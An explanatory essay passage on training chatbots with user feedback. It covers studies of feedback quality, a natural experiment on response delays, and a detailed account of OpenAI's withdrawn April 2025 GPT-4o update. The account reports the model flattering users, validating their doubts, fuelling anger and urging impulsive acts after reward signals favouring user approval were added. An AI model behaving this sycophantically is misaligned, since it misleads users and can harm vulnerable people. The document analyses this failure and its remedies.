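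With feedback from real conversations, the judge picked the version that had dealt with the complaint in only 34% of cases for the large model and 54% for the small one, though some of the remaining verdicts may have been ties. These figures are less certain. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used another automated check to decide whether an answer had dealt with the complaint, and on real conversations it agreed with a human annotator only slightly more than expected by chance (kappa = 0.24). On the damaged answers, where the researchers knew the error, kappa was 0.81.

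These results also bear on Jin and colleagues' experiment, in which training on unfiltered rewrites appeared to help very little. A language model judged the outcome and may have missed some improvements. The filter that made the training work better may also have removed some good rewrites.

Even accurate feedback may apply only to the person who gave it. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says that it should be vegan, a chatbot shouldn't give everyone vegan recipes. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a language model sort real feedback by whether it would apply to everyone who asked the same question, and the model classified only 47.9% of it that way. The share could be lower in casual conversation, where a good reply depends more on the user's mood and sense of humour. A chatbot could use the remaining feedback to adapt to individual users, but this might make it more likely to agree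 with them.

### Slow answers and instant answers

Natural experiments, in which events outside users' control change their experience almost at random, can sometimes separate cause from correlation in logs. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait?*, used delays from overloaded servers to study how waiting for an answer affects people's votes and whether they ask another question. Two of their three studies used Compar:IA, the French government's model comparison site, where visitors can vote for the better of two models and send both a follow-up question.

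Hard questions tend to get long answers that take more time to write, so directly comparing fast and slow answers would be misleading. Chen and colleagues first calculated how much longer each answer took than was usual for the same model, month and amount of text. They then averaged this delay over the same model's answers to *other* visitors that day. A high average indicates congestion, which has little to do with the visitor's own question. Finally, they estimated how behaviour changed with the part of the delay that congestion predicted. The method assumes that congestion affects visitors only by making them wait for answers, but an overloaded server may also slow down the rest of the website.

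From March 2026, when a visitor entered a prompt that a model had recently answered, the site also chose at random whether to have the model write a new answer or to reuse a stored one. New answers appeared gradually as the model wrote them, while stored answers appeared almost at once. The table shows the effects in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Change | Chance of winning a vote | Chance that the visitor asks another question |
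|---|---|---|
| Congestion doubles the wait | −2.0 (−5.4 to +1.4) | −1.4 (−2.7 to 0) |
| The answer appears at once | −25.8 (−34.4 to −17.2) | +0.8 (−0.3 to +1.9) |

Longer waits had no detectable effect on votes but made people slightly less likely to continue. The congestion estimate for continuation is only just distinguishable from zero. A simpler comparison of answers that took more or less time than usual, based on 324,029 conversations, gives a similar and much more precise result. In that comparison, most of the drop came from very long waits. Visitors in the slowest tenth of conversations, where the median wait was 111 seconds, were 3.6 percentage points less likely to ask a second question than those in the fastest tenth. On average, 23% of visitors asked a second question.

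A vote between two answers doesn't measure a delay that affects both, because the visitor can still prefer one. But the visitor has waited for both and may not want to wait again. In Chai's test of deliberate delays on a companion app, one extra second similarly made conversations 3% shorter.

Showing an answer all at once had the opposite pattern, with a large effect on votes and no detectable effect on continuation. Chen and colleagues compared 265 answers that visitors had seen in both forms. The same text won 57% of its decisive votes when it appeared gradually and 29% when it appeared at once, so the wording doesn't explain the difference. Visitors were more likely to call the instant version superficial or incorrect. They may have assumed that less work went into it or found gradual text easier to follow, but the data can't separate these explanations. The result for continuation is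 weaker evidence, because the repeated prompts were mostly short questions or school exercises and fewer than one visitor in ten asked anything further.

Chen and colleagues also examined 4.4 million replies in WildChat, where people used ChatGPT for their own purposes and didn't vote. Users were again less likely to send another message after a slow reply. The estimate based on congestion showed a clear effect for GPT-3.5 but not for GPT-4 and later models, so the effect of waiting on users of current assistants is less certain. Users may also end a conversation because they got what they needed.

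Differences in response time complicate comparisons between a fast model and a slower one that reasons before it answers. If people send fewer messages to the slower model, they may dislike its replies or just dislike waiting. A developer could test this by delaying the fast model's replies to a random group of users so that their waits match the slower model's, and then comparing reply rates and ratings.

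## The withdrawn GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, largely because users in an A/B test had liked it. It withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic, then published two accounts of why it had released the update and what had gone wrong. Newspaper reporters have since added details from employees.

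### What changed in training

Most of the technical detail comes from the second account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). To update GPT-4o, OpenAI first trained a model to imitate good responses, then used reinforcement learning with several reward signals, including whether an answer was correct, helpful and safe, and whether users liked it. The relative weights of these signals shaped what the model learned.

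The April update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI doesn't say what the primary signal measured or how much weight any signal had.

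According to OpenAI, besides complimenting users, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

### The case for release and the warnings

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, describes how OpenAI chose this version. It draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, some of them anonymous. Engineers made many candidates, kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety, and tried those on some of ChatGPT's users. Staff came to call the best performer HH. The table combines the newspaper's account with OpenAI's.

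| Measure | Result for the update | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good | Sycophancy, which no release test tracked |
| Safety tests | Among the best candidates | Harm to users who had no bad intentions |
| Users' preferences in the A/B test | Favourable | Whether the answers were honest |
| Daily return in the A/B test | Favourable, according to four employees | Why people came back |
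| Hands-on testing by experts | Some said it felt slightly off | How common the problem was |

Ratings and engagement agreed here. People preferred the new version's responses and were more likely to return the next day, so a developer who required both measures to improve would still have released it. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, return visits are a better guide than conversation length, but people may sincerely want to go back to a chatbot that praises them, especially if they believe the praise.

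The warning came from people who used the model and judged it for themselves, in what OpenAI calls a "vibe check". The two sources differ on how specific it was. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found that HH was too eager to prolong conversations and validated users too extravagantly. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if that discussion never reached the formal test results. If it did reach the people making the decision, they overruled a fairly precise diagnosis.

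OpenAI says it released the update because of positive signals from users who had tried it, and that the decision was a mistake. The company had no release test for sycophancy, although the problem was well known and Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022.

### Why users in the test may have missed it

Once everyone had the update, the most vocal users hated it and immediately complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. When someone mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential".

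The people who complained may simply have had different tastes from the average user in the A/B test. OpenAI gave another explanation in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, saying it hadn't fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Users may enjoy compliments at first and later tire of them. But the complaints began at once, so gradual fatigue can't be the whole explanation. Public release also let people compare answers. Someone who receives one enthusiastic reply may take it as a verdict on their idea, and only realise that the chatbot praises almost anything after seeing what it told other people.

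A small A/B test can also easily miss serious harm to a few users. Later in 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, a test with 10,000 users on each version would include about seven such people in each group. If the new version doubled that number to 14, the difference could easily be due to chance. With 100,000 users on each version, a rise from 70 to 140 would be clear, but only if OpenAI checked for those signs. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, in April OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress.

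### The withdrawal

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. It monitored usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday had decided the model's behaviour was unacceptable. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, to quickly reduce the model's sycophancy. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

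OpenAI described the restored version as more balanced. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included the restored version, which was released in late March and known internally as GG. OpenAI didn't go back further because it didn't want to lose GG's improvements in mathematics, science and coding. The rollback therefore removed the worst version, but the company didn't consider its replacement free of the problem.

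The newspaper found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people were hospitalised and three died. The update was available for less than a week, and some of the conversations began before it or continued long after it, so these cases are mainly evidence about ChatGPT in general. They don't by themselves establish that the chatbot caused the crises.

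### How far user feedback was to blame

OpenAI first blamed "short-term feedback". In a more cautious account three days later, it said that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift, but that each of the changes may have played a part. Memory also made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly. The Times report is closer to OpenAI's first account. It says the teams examining HH found they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

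Feedback could have been the largest cause without being sufficient. Suppose, as an invented example, that the primary reward signal scores a candid answer 1.0 point higher than a flattering one. Three changes then shift the difference towards the flattering answer: thumbs feedback by 0.6 and two others by 0.3 each. Any two of these changes would leave the candid answer ahead, but all three put the flattering answer ahead by 0.2. Feedback accounts for half of the shift, yet removing any one of the changes would have prevented the failure.

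OpenAI could measure how much feedback contributed by retraining the April version without the thumbs signal, then without each of the other changes, and testing each resulting model for sycophancy. Neither account reports such an experiment. Both support the claim that user feedback contributed, but not that feedback alone would have produced the same model. Other evidence makes it plausible that feedback contributed substantially. Meta found that thumbs-ups often follow flattering farewells, and participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments rated sycophantic advice higher than critical advice.

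OpenAI added the extra thumbs signal in April, so it can't explain why the March version was already sycophantic, but an older source of user feedback might. Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) report in the Wall Street Journal article *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* that OpenAI had trained GPT-4o on users' choices between two answers. ChatGPT showed people such pairs millions of times a day. Staff called the method LUPO, short for "local user preference optimization".

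According to Schechner and colleagues, early versions trained heavily on these choices improved little on OpenAI's internal tests of subjects such as science and reasoning, but one that OpenAI entered anonymously on Arena did far better than expected. Arena's voters make much the same kind of choice as the users whose preferences trained the model, so their approval mainly showed that the training had worked as intended and was weak evidence of any broader improvement.

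Engagement also rose, and one person who worked on the model described the increase in daily active users as a "wow" bump. The increase was measured on internal dashboards while ChatGPT was growing quickly for many reasons, so it doesn't show how much came from training on users' choices. The A/B test of HH is better evidence that the model's behaviour affected whether people came back, though OpenAI hasn't given the size of the effect in either of its accounts. Some employees had warned before April that relying too heavily on user signals could make the model unsafe.

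The update did well on both ratings and return visits, but its developer still judged it a mistake. One example can't show how often that happens. Companies seldom publish a detailed history of an ordinary release, so the many updates for which favourable ratings were a good guide would attract much less attention. Another company's feedback might also have a different effect, depending on who rates the answers, what the other reward signals favour and how much weight each signal receives.

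### Changes to the release process

After the rollback, OpenAI said that problems with a model's behaviour, including deception, unreliability and personality, could now block a release, as safety problems already could. It committed to blocking a launch on the basis of indirect measurements or testers' judgement, even if the A/B results were good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to the release process and planned to let some volunteers try new versions before launch.

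The commitment about testers' judgement addresses the April decision most directly, but it is the hardest to apply. Testers will sometimes dislike a harmless change in tone, and a rule that let any of them stop a release would block many good updates. To make testers' judgement easier to weigh, a developer could ask them to record specific concerns before they see the A/B results, then check which concerns were justified. The sycophancy tests are simpler to use, but they can detect only the forms of flattery their designers thought to include.

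OpenAI has since published more tests of this kind. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) added benchmarks for emotional reliance and mental health. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presented tests for whether models follow the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. The Spec already discouraged sycophancy in April 2025, so these tests address a gap between what the company wanted and what it measured.

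### Time spent and return visits

In August 2025, OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* that it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people left having done what they came for, and that spending less time in ChatGPT was often a sign that the product had worked. It added reminders to take a break during long sessions. It also said it was improving how it measured long-term usefulness, instead of relying on whether someone liked an answer in the moment.

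OpenAI still tracked whether people came back each day, week or month, which it took as a sign that ChatGPT was useful enough to return to. This is more defensible than maximising time. A person who gets a quick answer and one who talks for five hours each add one to the count of daily users, so keeping someone talking does not directly raise the count. However, the April update, HH, had improved daily return. Tracking daily return while ignoring session length would not have caught the problem, and the result would have counted in the update's favour.

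OpenAI could also use the break reminders to test for moreishness. If it showed them to a random half of users in long sessions, it could compare how soon each group stopped and how satisfied each group was the next day.

### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

OpenAI released GPT-5 that month and described it as "less effusively agreeable" than GPT-4o, with fewer unnecessary emojis. PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér*, a Hungarian press report from October 2026, cites OpenAI's own figures from targeted tests, in which 14.5% of GPT-4o's replies and under 6% of GPT-5's were sycophantic. In OpenAI's early measurements from real use, sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying ones.

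Many people complained that the new model was cold, and some felt they had lost a friend. Schechner and colleagues quote a user who told Altman that the bonds people had formed with GPT-4o were "a measure of success". Altman restored the older model for paying subscribers.

These protests don't show that people wanted to be deceived. GPT-5 had replaced a familiar chatbot without much warning, and it differed from GPT-4o in many ways besides sycophancy. Someone might miss the warmth, the jokes or the writing style and still prefer honest advice. Protests also come from the people who care most, so they are a poor guide to what the average user thought. OpenAI later estimated that 0.15% of users showed signs of potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, that would be about 1.2 million people, enough to produce many complaints but hardly affect an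 average rating.

Users' attachment to a model also makes retention harder to interpret. If a company removes that model, some users will leave even if the replacement is better for them, and their departures would count against the replacement in an A/B test. Comparing the versions among new users, who have no previous model to miss, would separate the effect of the change from the quality of the new version. OpenAI would still need to follow those users long enough to see whether they became attached too.

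### Renewed pressure to use the signals

By October 2025, OpenAI was worried about competition. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users and declared a "Code Orange". A linked memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI's spokeswoman, Hannah Wong, told the newspaper that the company was building ChatGPT to help users thrive, and repeated that return visits show it is useful. The company also let users choose between personalities such as "candid" and "friendly". Offering a choice may suit differing tastes better than a single default, but people who are vulnerable to flattery may also be the most likely to choose a flattering personality.

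In December, Altman declared a "code red" and told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". His memo gave topping Arena's leaderboard as an example of what this should achieve. According to Schechner and colleagues, Altman believed that OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects of training on user feedback and could now benefit from it. OpenAI told the Journal that it had adjusted its training to keep feedback from having too much influence, and that it balanced feedback against expert review, safety systems and extensive testing.

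Developers can use more feedback without repeating the April failure. OpenAI pointed out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so engineers can use it to find errors without rewarding whatever earns praise. The risk grows when developers use the same preferences both to train the model and to decide whether it is ready, because the model may have learned to please users in ways that the final test can't tell apart from usefulness. Arena's votes aren't an independent check on this, for the reason already given.

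Growth remained a goal for OpenAI. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) relays a report that ChatGPT had missed the company's target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025. Such a target gives managers a reason to favour a version that brings more people back, though it doesn't require engineers to make the chatbot flattering.

OpenAI's stated aims have moved further from short-term approval. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which OpenAI published on 29 October 2026, announced a version organised around five values, including faithfulness to human intent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage warning against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval". According to the passage, the model should consider how users might respond to information or consequences they had overlooked,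 but leave the decision to them. For instance, it might point out that someone could regret sending an angry email. Mowshowitz objects that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance for difficult cases.

A description of good behaviour also doesn't determine how much a thumbs-up counts in training. Meta has been more specific, explaining why it keeps predicted thumbs-ups out of reinforcement learning, and Anthropic has published a test of whether its reward model favours disempowering replies. Comparable information from OpenAI would be how much weight user feedback has in its current training and how sycophancy changes as that weight rises.
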